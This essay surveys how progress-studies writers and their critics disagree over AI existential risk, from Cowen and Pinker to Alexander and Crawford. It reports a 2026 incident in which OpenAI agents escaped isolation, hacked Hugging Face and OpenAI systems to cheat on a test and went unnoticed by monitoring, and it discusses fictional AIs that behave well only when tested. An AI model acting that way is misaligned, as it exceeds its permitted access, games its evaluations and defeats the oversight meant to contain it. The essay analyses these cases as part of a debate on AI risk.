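# How the Progress Studies Movement Divides over AI Risk

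## What the progress movement is and where it parted over AI

Progress studies is a loose movement of economists, writers, technologists and company founders who believe that scientific, technological and economic progress is good, that it has slowed, and that people can speed it up again. The name comes from an article that the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published in The Atlantic in July 2019. The movement's members disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and those who think it could disagree about what to do.

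### The 2019 article and what grew from it

Cowen and Collison defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen posted the definition on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress* (2019), along with their complaint that scholars study pieces of the subject and seldom meet. Someone who wants to know how to find and train the most talented students, for example, has to read psychometricians on tests, sociologists on networks, anthropologists on circumstances and economists on the neighborhoods that produce inventors. Cowen and Collison wanted one field to address such practical questions directly. They also wanted it to explain why invention clusters in small places, such as northern England in the late 18th century or Silicon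 Valley now, and whether anyone can create those conditions deliberately.

Cowen and Collison placed progress studies closer to medicine than to biology because its goal is "to treat, not merely to understand," in a passage of their article quoted in New Savanna's *A call for progress studies* (2019), a blogger's commentary. A student of progress would go beyond an anthropologist's effort to understand scientists and ask how they and their funders ought to behave. Cowen and Collison proposed to judge the field by how many universities, agencies and companies adopted its recommendations.

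Critics answered that historians and economists of innovation already did this work. Cowen replied that the article had discussed its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. Adam Thierer, a more sympathetic technology policy analyst, judged such a field possible in *What is Progress Studies?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2019), and worth the effort even if it turned out to be an inexact science. The movement that followed involved few university departments and took place mostly in magazines, nonprofits and a yearly conference.

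Jason Crawford, a former software manager and startup founder, started a blog on the history of technology in 2017. He turned it into a nonprofit in August 2021, according to EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress*. The nonprofit, now called the Roots of Progress Institute, trains writers through a fellowship and runs the conference, with Cowen and Collison as advisors. Crawford is the closest the movement has to a spokesman, and his book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, is forthcoming from MIT Press.

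The magazine Works in Progress began in 2020 and publishes long essays on growth, housing, medicine and the history of technology. Collison lists its founding among the responses to the 2019 article. Stripe acquired the magazine in 2022, according to The Narrative's *Sam Bowman (Head of Publishing @ Stripe)*, a podcast interview with the magazine's editor. The editors said at the time that they kept their editorial independence.

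Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in January 2022. Their founding essay, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), named three initial subjects: how government funds science, how the United States attracts foreign talent, and how to prevent pandemics. The institute's mission is to accelerate scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future." The last clause seems to reflect the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Stapp and Watney said they had borrowed its way of choosing subjects (important, neglected, tractable).

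Progress groups also took money from effective altruists. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists a $1.6 million grant to the institute from Open Philanthropy, the largest effective-altruist funder, and $480,000 from the Future Fund, alongside support from the brothers Patrick and John Collison. Crawford's nonprofit also received money from Open Philanthropy and from two funds that exist largely to reduce the risk of human extinction. So the later dispute over AI was between groups that already shared donors and readers.

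They also share a venue. The Progress Conference has met since 2024 at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus run by people from the effective-altruist and rationalist scenes. The second meeting drew over 350 people, according to Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025*. According to the institute's *Progress Conference 2026*, the third, on October 8–11, 2026, has about 400 invited guests and three tracks, including one on security and resilience that covers AI safety, biodefense and supply chains.

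### The strands and the shared belief

In June 2024, Crawford described the movement's main groups in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange of letters with Clara Collier, editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. He listed libertarian-leaning people who treat economic growth as a moral imperative, "supply-side progressives" on the left who want government to help produce more of what people need, and advocates of "American dynamism" on the right. Other people in the movement focus on a single cause that cuts across these groups. YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard") want cities to allow more housing, science reformers (whose subject is called metascience) want to change how research gets funded, and ecomodernists want to solve environmental problems with technology and growth.

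Several of the same groups contribute to the "abundance" movement associated with the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, and outsiders often confuse it with the progress movement. Ruy Teixeira, a political analyst who attended the 2025 conference, found the progress crowd more politically mixed, more entrepreneurial, and far more optimistic about technology in general than the abundance crowd, which leans left and mostly hopes to influence the Democratic Party.

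Crawford wrote that everyone in the movement believes science, technology and economic growth are good and that we should have more of them. Most also accept the stagnation thesis, which holds that technological and economic progress in rich countries has slowed since about 1970. Cowen had argued this in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, which, as Jon Baskin recounts in an interview with him, described the United States as stuck on a "technological plateau." Stapp and Watney pointed to a long decline in productivity growth, and to a New York subway extension that costs up to 15 times more per kilometer than one elsewhere. Crawford considers progress fragile, because in most of history inventive periods were short and then died out. He contrasts this with the effective altruists, who in his view tend to think technology will advance rapidly whatever anyone does. Much of the dispute over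 AI starts from this difference, because people who worry that progress is failing will react very differently to a proposal to slow down than people who worry that it is out of control.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The term covers asteroids and engineered plagues as well as AI. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of a worldwide disaster from which humanity could recover.

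Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Those who fear it mostly worry that such systems will go on to surpass people and act on aims of their own. Alignment is the work of preventing that by getting AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their goals as rules, so a system may learn an aim that resembles the intended one during training but departs from it later. Misuse is a separate danger, because a system that obeys perfectly could still help someone build a biological weapon.

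P(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People in Bay Area AI circles have argued about the danger for years. By October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and a researcher had publicly quit Anthropic, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) was defining the term for a general American audience as "the probability that AI kills us all."

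Collier takes the danger seriously, but she too has complaints about putting a number on it. She has been in conversations where one person meant extinction and another meant a future in which AI overlords keep humans on Earth as a kind of nature preserve. She also thinks a precise figure can suggest more rigor than went into it. Crawford's objection is more fundamental. He told her that many in the progress movement decline to give a number at all because they see the matter as one of Knightian uncertainty, where no probability can sensibly be assigned. Collier disagreed. She replied that the arguments for AI risk rest on technologies that exist today and on how they might perform over the next few years or decades, and that calling the outcome unknowable amounts to claiming that nobody can make any predictions about AI progress. She thought it more plausible to say that the case against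 doom is overwhelming, though that is a factual claim that one would have to defend.

### The car on the highway

The split first showed clearly in June 2021, before ChatGPT, and AI was only part of it. Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on the effective altruists' forum (EA stands for effective altruism, XR for existential risk). In his analogy, all of humanity is in a car on the highway of progress. Both camps like the trip and would go faster if they could be sure of not crashing. The people worried about existential risk think the car is out of control. They want a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates, and might even slow down. The progress camp thinks the car is already slowing and wants to accelerate first, though it would also welcome better steering.

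He then listed four things he did not understand about the other side. The first was how it weighed slower progress against extinction risk. If faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, he thought, failing to speed up was itself close to a global catastrophe. Accepting that loss for a slightly lower risk of extinction seemed to him like falling for Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous stake can justify any sacrifice. Second, he asked whether they considered new technology good or bad by default. Crawford thought it good by default, though he allowed for safety projects and even a short moratorium in a particular field, as geneticists had once or twice adopted. Third, he asked what the moral and social progress they wanted first would look like in practice. Fourth, he asked about the other passengers in the car, many of whom were shouting to stop, turn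 round or wreck it.

One respondent answered the mugging charge by saying that the chances involved were not tiny, since the AI safety community as a whole might reduce the risk of extinction by about three percentage points. Another revised the car metaphor, suggesting that progress people treat the highway as a road trip, where time is short and the sights along the way are the point, while many effective altruists treat it as a one-way move to a place where their descendants will live for good. On a move, arriving matters enormously and speed hardly matters. The respondent estimated that a delay of ten million years would forfeit about 1 percent of what the future could hold. This reasoning holds only for someone who gives people in the far future as much weight as people alive now, and Crawford does not.

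A third respondent denied that effective altruists wanted to stop progress. The respondent argued that most growth has little effect on extinction risk either way, because only a small part of it goes into dangerous fields or protection against them. Money spent directly on AI safety and defense against biological weapons would therefore achieve more than a general push for growth, even for people alive today.

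Crawford pointed his readers to a recent post by Max Daniel, an effective altruist, that also compared the two camps. Both camps regard the Industrial Revolution as an immense gain in human welfare that most people undervalue. Effective altruists would rank the hydrogen bomb alongside it as a turning point, because the bomb gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Both camps count permanent stagnation as a disaster, but effective altruists think it less likely than an engineered pandemic or a misaligned AI. They favor differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and they see the progress camp as indiscriminately optimistic. Progress people tend to answer that the dangers are unreal or that only more innovation across the board can reduce them.

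By the end of the thread the gap had narrowed to what looked like a difference of priorities. Crawford said he was happy to see money go into AI safety and laboratory biosafety, but he objected to any suggestion that people should not try to accelerate progress at all. The effective altruists who answered him mostly said they were not suggesting that. One of them said he would not ask anyone to stop progress in general, but added that it might do harm in specific areas, and named AGI. In 2021 this exception could seem minor. Once AI became the fastest-moving technology in the world, most of the argument was about the exception, and people who had agreed about supersonic jets and subway costs had to decide whether it applied.

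At the movement's 2024 conference, most people one writer talked to were worried about AI safety and unsure where AI was heading. The writer, whose notes the Roots of Progress Institute reprints, had expected them to be natural accelerationists. Most "continued to awkwardly support AI anyway," out of loyalty to progress. The writer acknowledged that this sample might be skewed.

### Who stands where

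Four positions have come out of this, and some of the best-known people arguing for them are outside the movement. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, and Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, share its optimism and many of its readers. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. Robin Hanson, an economist and Cowen's colleague at George Mason University, is also close to the movement but fits less neatly. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he found a sudden takeover unlikely and treated AI successors as something like humanity's descendants.

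Cowen argued in a March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee where AI leads and that society should go ahead with it. Two writers from outside the movement replied within days: Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Both come from the rationalist community, sympathize with much of the progress agenda and think AI poses a grave danger.

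Crawford holds that AI creates real risk and that people should find and reduce it through technical work, such as testing models before release. The Institute for Progress takes a similar position. In October 2023 its co-chief executive, Caleb Watney, told a congressional hearing that it works to speed up science and steer emerging technologies (Watney, 2023, *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney*). Noah Smith, an economics blogger who wrote about the 2024 conference, argued in 2023 that language models would not destroy humanity, but wrote in 2026 that he had become more worried. Collison's page on the 2019 article contains nothing about AI risk.

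| Position on AI catastrophe | Who has taken it, and when | Relation to the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible | Steven Pinker (2018); Marc Andreessen (2023); Robin Hanson, who would also accept AI successors (2023) | Adjacent |
| Unpredictable, so go ahead | Tyler Cowen (March 2023) | Co-founder |
| Real, and reducible by technical work and steering | Jason Crawford, in Collier and Crawford (June 2024); Watney (October 2023) | Members |
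| Serious enough to fear | Noah Smith (2026, after dismissing it in 2023) | Participant |
| Serious enough to fear | Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) | Outside interlocutors |

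## Whether AI is one more tool or a new kind of technology

People who see AI as one more tool can apply the progress movement's usual approach to technology, which is to expect accidents, fix their causes, and keep building. Steven Pinker gave the best-known defense of that position in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), before language models could write a coherent page, and he has stood by most of it since.

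### Pinker's argument

One of the two main parts of Pinker's case concerns motives. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not determine the end. Humans combine intelligence with a desire for dominance because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped both. An engineer who builds a machine to solve problems has no reason to give it that desire, so the machine could be extremely intelligent and have no goal beyond its assigned task.

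The other part concerns how much intelligence can do. Pinker objects to the idea that enough intelligence can solve any problem. He thinks of it as a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and poor at others. Reasoning alone also cannot show how a new drug will behave in a human body, so somebody has to give it to patients and wait. On this view, a machine that reasoned a million times faster than a chemist would still spend most of its time waiting for chemical reactions.

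Pinker applies both points to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He argues that the story depends on engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and on a machine that can outwit humanity but cannot work out what its makers meant. He thinks that weighing several aims against each other is part of intelligence, and so a system that could not do it would not be very intelligent.

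None of this depends on doubting that machines can think. Throughout his career, Pinker has championed the computational theory of mind, which treats thought as information processing. He objects to how people reason from thinking machines to doom. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him accusing the AI-risk community of stacking one dubious assumption on another without drawing on evolutionary biology, psychology or the history of technology. The blogger commented above the quotation, "He is harsh, but my view is not far from his."

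Arithmetic gives the complaint about stacked assumptions some support. If an argument needs five independent steps and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 17 percent. But that is close to the odds of extinction that some of the people Pinker criticizes give, and it would be a very high chance of extinction. The complaint therefore refutes certainty about doom but is much weaker against worry about it.

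The point about motives has a similar limit. It works against stories in which a robot develops a grudge, but the standard argument for AI risk does not need one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay mostly on the skeptics' side, sets that argument out fairly. An agent that wants the world to go a certain way has reason to control anything that gives it leverage over the result, which could mean nearly every resource. That brings it into conflict with everyone else who wants those resources, whether or not it wants to dominate them. The essay notes that an agent that is easy to satisfy, or that cares only about the near future, has much less reason to grab control. So the risk depends a good deal on what aims training produces, and Pinker's point about evolution does not settle that.

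### Deutsch, Andreessen and "normal technology"

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) has many admirers among progress writers, reaches a similar optimism from nearly opposite premises. Pinker doubts that general intelligence is one thing, while Deutsch thinks that it is, that people already have it, and that nothing could have a higher grade of it. In his account, people are distinctive because they create explanations. Darwin, for example, guessed at natural selection, an idea that was in nobody's data, and then criticized the guess. A being that can do this can in principle understand anything that has an explanation, so a superintelligence could not have a higher kind of understanding. A machine might have more speed and memory, but people can use machines to get more of both.

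Deutsch concludes that enlarging a program that recombines its training data will not produce a mind, because someone first has to work out how creativity operates, which he considers an unsolved problem in philosophy. If somebody does solve it, he thinks the resulting AGI will be a person who deserves a person's rights and whom others can argue out of bad ideas. He therefore considers it both wrong and dangerous to bind an AGI to its makers' wishes, since enslaved people tend to rebel. He accepts that an AGI could do evil, as humans do, and expects society to deal with it as it deals with humans.

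Deutsch's claim about existing programs looks weaker now than when he first made it. On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith points to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI says one of its models solved in 2026. Forecasters had given that only a small chance of happening soon. A follower of Deutsch can answer that a proof within existing mathematics is different from a new theory of the world, and perhaps it is. But a system could break into computers or help design a virus without producing an explanation in Deutsch's sense. His argument about personhood is also only partly reassuring, because human groups with a large advantage over others have often treated them terribly.

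In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen gives the bluntest version of the argument that AI is one more tool. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, that evolution did not prepare it to fight for survival, and that it has no more wants than a toaster. He also calls the fear of AI unscientific because those who hold it do not say what evidence would change their minds or how anyone would recognize the danger zone. It is reasonable to ask them for this. His claim that AI has no wants, however, depends on what "want" means. A chess program may not want to win in any sense that requires being alive, but it will take an undefended queen, and its opponent does best by predicting its moves as if it wanted to win.

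The most developed case for treating AI as one more tool comes from outside the movement, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal." They argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as those did, and that people can remain in control of it without any breakthrough in aligning superintelligent minds.

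In their argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that an AI system has only as much power as people and institutions give it. Before a company lets a system run anything important, the system has to do well at less important work. A system that misread its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximizer does would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. For systems that people do not fully trust, Narayanan and Kapoor point to methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and limiting software to the permissions it needs. They are skeptical of relying on the model's own good behavior to prevent misuse. A model asked to draft a marketing email cannot tell whether the email will be used for fraud, so they would rely more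 on defenses such as email filters.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also notes that railroads, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA all came under some kind of government standards, and that the most successful approaches paired clear rules with procedures that kept costs down. The essay suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in claims about AI to see how much more plausible they become. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help design a universal vaccine. Stopping AI could mean losing benefits like the vaccine. The two uses don't necessarily balance, though, because a vaccine has to arrive before the virus has spread, and someone has to manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

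### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who had answered Cowen in 2023, challenged Pinker on X to defend his view in a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that staged debates reward showmanship, and repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

According to a Chinese news summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He noted the irony that many of the people driving the race came from the circles that had warned about it.

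Pinker's main argument was that the doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI, and then to omniscience. Alexander replied that his argument needs only the ordinary meaning of the word, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass humans. He granted that improvement will eventually level off, but saw no argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below the human level.

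Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added a third to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do the sum. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took part in the emails, recalled that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and his own side by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that current models could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He doubted that models would improve exponentially, though they have improved a great deal since.

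Alexander also answered the claim that intelligence is not one thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI models, he cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Models are still better than people at some things and worse at others, but he argued that if every ability keeps improving, the weak ones will eventually pass the human level too. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper on the impossibility of machines larger than humans. Although the paper is right that size is not one quantity, since a snake can be very long but only a few inches tall, a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

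Alexander has the stronger argument on this part, because he needs only that newer systems improve at most things together, and so far they have. The benchmark record bears less on the other half of Pinker's claim, that observation and experiment limit what any mind can know, because most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. AI's clearest recent successes are in mathematics, where Pinker's theory would predict them, since proofs don't require experiments.

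Biology is a harder test. Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligent AI could design a doomsday virus, because the data needed to predict how one would behave do not exist. Smith thinks experts mistake what is difficult for humans for what is difficult in general. He notes that linguists had the whole internet to study and still could not write down how language works, while AI learned to use it. This is a fair warning about experts, but it is not evidence that AI could design such a virus, because AI learned language from an enormous supply of text and the biologists say their field has no equivalent.

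On motives, Pinker repeated in his letter that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate and assumes a machine that pursues one goal to the point of madness. Alexander worries that a system can end up with goals its builders did not intend, which requires neither a wish to dominate nor a single goal. They were largely addressing different questions, and both can be right, since Pinker was denying that intelligence brings bad goals with it and Alexander was denying that training reliably produces good ones.

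In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker also called Alexander's estimates of the odds of human extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, "moods with decimal points." Robbins (2026) took up the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in which Rand marks both men's work.

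Robbins has her Ayn Rand character notice how little Pinker and Alexander differ in practice. Both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. According to IT之家, the risks Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. His remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. They disagree mostly about whether the danger justifies the slowdown, and their answers depend on what kind of thing they think AI is.

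### Comparing AI with earlier dangers

Some people have wondered for years whether AI is a new kind of technology without becoming doomers. In his 2026 essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer," Dean Ball recalls walking around Stanford three years earlier and wondering whether AI was something new or followed the pattern of other emerging technologies. One way to answer the question is to list the features that supposedly make AI different and check which of them earlier technologies had.

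| Claimed feature of AI | Fire | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Corporations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals | No | No | No, though evolution can make them seem to | Yes, through people |
| Copies itself | Spreads while fuel lasts | No | Yes | Slowly, by hiring and buying |
| Replaces the inventor | No | No | No | No, it employs inventors |
| Improves itself | No | No | Mutates without direction | Yes, at human speed |
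| May leave no second chance | Rarely, most fires stay local | Yes, in a large war | Yes, in a bad enough release | Rarely |

AI is not the first technology with goals. Corporations have them too, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A large company pursues profit, outlives its staff and commands more skill and money than any individual. Some companies have done great harm that way, as when oil companies sold leaded gasoline for decades after doctors had warned against it. Yet no company has come close to destroying humanity, and a skeptic can fairly ask why a goal-seeking AI would be worse. Part of the answer is that a company consists of people. They need clean air, they can refuse orders, and they can go to the newspapers, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026 saying that his industry might kill everyone.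 An automated company would lose that restraint, so AI may be the first technology that can pursue goals without relying on people to carry them out.

Copying alone is an old danger, since fire and germs spread without help and can do terrible damage. But a germ carries a small and fairly fixed set of abilities, while someone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system along with everything it can do. A human expert, by contrast, takes decades to train and eventually dies. Just as fire needs fuel, AI needs chips and electricity, which people own for now.

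The strongest reason to put AI in a category of its own is probably that it could replace the inventor, which is true of none of the four comparisons. People had to think of each new version of every earlier technology, which gave society a little time to catch up. The prospect of more inventors also excites many in the progress movement. Pinker's point about experiments applies here, since an automated chemist still has to run the reaction, but much of the work in software and mathematics has no such delay.

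**Self-improvement.** Some of the people building AI expect it to begin improving itself soon. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people could lose control of the process. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the same possibility as a reason for slowing down. These are forecasts, and executives have reasons to make their products sound powerful, though calling for a slowdown doesn't fit that motive well. Companies have improved themselves for centuries by putting profits into research, and none has far outgrown the rest of the economy. But people did that research, at human speed. Once AI does most of it, the history of corporations is a poor guide, and how fast AI could improve itself depends on how much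 time and hardware each round of experiments needs.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer at the Astera Institute, would object to asking whether AI is unique. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) treats superintelligence as one case of a recurring problem, which is that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. He sees the same pattern in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering. This seems right about misuse. The danger of AI-designed viruses, for example, comes mostly from biology, and a well-equipped laboratory could create it without AI. His view fits less well with the fear that an AI system will act on its own aims, because viruses and nanomachines don't have aims.

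### Learning from failure

The last row of the table matters a great deal because the optimists' confidence rests largely on trial and error. People learned to use fire safely through accidents. After the Great Fire of 1666, London required builders to use brick and stone. Airliners became safe because investigators examined crash after crash and manufacturers fixed the problems they found. Narayanan and Kapoor extend this approach to AI, and so does Pinker when he remarks in *Enlightenment Now* that engineers develop technologies step by step, test them, and keep adjusting them.

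Trial and error also has a better record than prediction. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who claims to have calculated the danger of AI in advance, whether their estimate is high or low.

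But some technologies do not allow a first failure. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to settle the question by calculation because the experiment might have ended the world. Their calculation was right, but in 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. The designers were leading physicists working with equations they understood, and nobody has equations of that quality for the behavior of an advanced AI.

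People who expect catastrophe put AI in this class. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that every test happens on systems too weak to kill everyone, so the first system strong enough to do so is a new case that humanity has to get right on the first attempt. The disagreement is about whether tests predict how a system will behave in use. If a device passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000, provided it behaves in use as it did in the trials. An AI that has become more capable since the trials may not, and one that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the tests. The AI in *AI 2027* does this, and in that story its good test results lead to people's deaths.

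Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that power grows gradually, and that a badly aimed system would fail visibly many times at low stakes before it could fail at high ones. Richard Hanania, a political writer who has argued on the skeptical side, had similarly supposed that an AI would have to work its way up to world domination through something like ordinary politics. His readers objected that killing everyone is easier than ruling them, and that an AI might skip the politics. If releasing one engineered virus is enough, an AI doesn't need a long, visible climb to power. The gradual view then depends on how well the most dangerous steps, such as ordering synthetic DNA, are controlled.

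### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

For years this argument was about hypothetical machines, but in July 2026 there was a real case to examine, which Jesse Singal describes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. A swarm of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) was supposed to be working in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate and coordinate, and ended up hacking both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it.

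Smith describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test by hacking companies. He worries that a future swarm might release an engineered virus for a similar reason.

The attack is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals. The agents worked toward an outcome, found means that OpenAI had not anticipated, and escaped the isolation meant to contain them. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they wanted anything in the way people do. The attack also looks like a small version of the mechanism that AI Impacts describes, in which a system seeks access and resources because they help with something else, even something as minor as a test score.

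Pinker's narrower claim holds up better. According to Smith, the agents were trying to get a result on a test, not to gain power over anyone. Such a limited, short-term aim gives a system little reason to seize everything, but it still led the agents to enter other companies' computers.

Neither Singal nor Smith reports that the agents spread by copying themselves, redesigned themselves, or hid for months while waiting to become stronger. These are some of the features that would make AI a new kind of danger. People who cite the attack as proof that AI will turn on humanity overstate the evidence.

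The attack gives some support to both sides of the argument over trial and error. It was an early, survivable failure of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts, and people responded to it. Amodei named it as a reason to slow down, and OpenAI later withheld a new model because of safety concerns. However, the normal-technology view relies on isolation and monitoring as ordinary controls, and at one of the world's leading AI companies the isolation failed and the monitoring did not detect the failure. Better engineering might fix that, as it did for airliners, but airline crashes are impossible to miss, and the company running this system learned of the failure from the victim.

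## Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead under radical uncertainty

Tyler Cowen thinks that AI will transform society, that nobody can tell how, and that Americans should build it anyway. Unlike Steven Pinker and Marc Andreessen, he doesn't claim to know enough about AI to dismiss the idea that it will destroy humanity. He made his argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution on March 27, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it that May. That same week, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, quit Google and said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

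### The steps of the argument

Cowen wrote the essay as a blog post, and its reasoning is a little scattered. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Most living Americans have known only unusually calm decades. Their country dominated much of the world, and no truly radical technology arrived. AI is ending the technological calm, and Ukraine and Taiwan may end the political one.
2. Nobody can foresee the long-run or even medium-run effects of a radical technology, though people can predict the short run imperfectly.
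3. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore improbable, including those in which it kills everyone.
4. Destruction is easier to describe than adjustment, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.
5. Staying put is not an option, because the calm will end with or without AI.
6. AI offers immense benefits, could help against other existential risks, and could extend American leadership a little longer. If Americans wait, China may get there first, and no international agreement is in prospect.

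Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge." He also wanted people to keep working on alignment, as engineers work to improve any technology. He had funded some of this work through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

For his argument to succeed, Cowen has to show both that predictions of doom deserve little trust and that building AI is better than the alternatives. Someone could agree with him about the predictions and still want to wait, just as someone who knew nothing about an airplane's condition might refuse to board it. Cowen raises this objection himself and answers that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI, so they might as well get something in return.

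Some readers disputed Cowen's claim that recent decades had been calm. Noah Smith called the essay very good in a tweet, but said that people had been living with truly radical technological change for over a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that he had gone from rotary phones to a life spent mostly online, and that Covid had upended everything within weeks. I think this matters little to Cowen's case, because if they are right, people have had more practice with upheaval than he supposed.

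### What Knightian uncertainty can justify

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished ordinary risk from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where the odds can't be calculated. A casino knows the odds at its roulette tables, but the founder of a business unlike any before it has no similar cases from which to calculate the chance of success. Cowen thinks AI's future is uncertain in the same way. He calls his attitude "radical agnosticism," and he dismisses confident optimists as readily as he does Eliezer Yudkowsky.

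Other defenders of technology share Cowen's distrust of numerical odds. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which two longtime critics of environmental doom-saying wrote after the Hugging Face attack, rejects putting odds on catastrophe but calls for careful examination of how one could happen. Cowen's advice to stop arguing about the scenarios doesn't follow from uncertainty about the odds, because people can study how a catastrophe might happen without knowing how likely it is.

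Agnosticism also does not settle whether to go ahead. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if people build advanced AI quickly, and *q* the chance if they build it slowly or not at all. Let *B* be the benefit of having it sooner, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. Building quickly is better when *B* is greater than (*p* − *q*) × *L*, and someone who refuses to estimate *p* cannot tell whether that is true. Economists have rules for choosing without probabilities. The best known is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of building AI is extinction and the worst outcome of waiting is a poorer century, the maximin choice is to wait.

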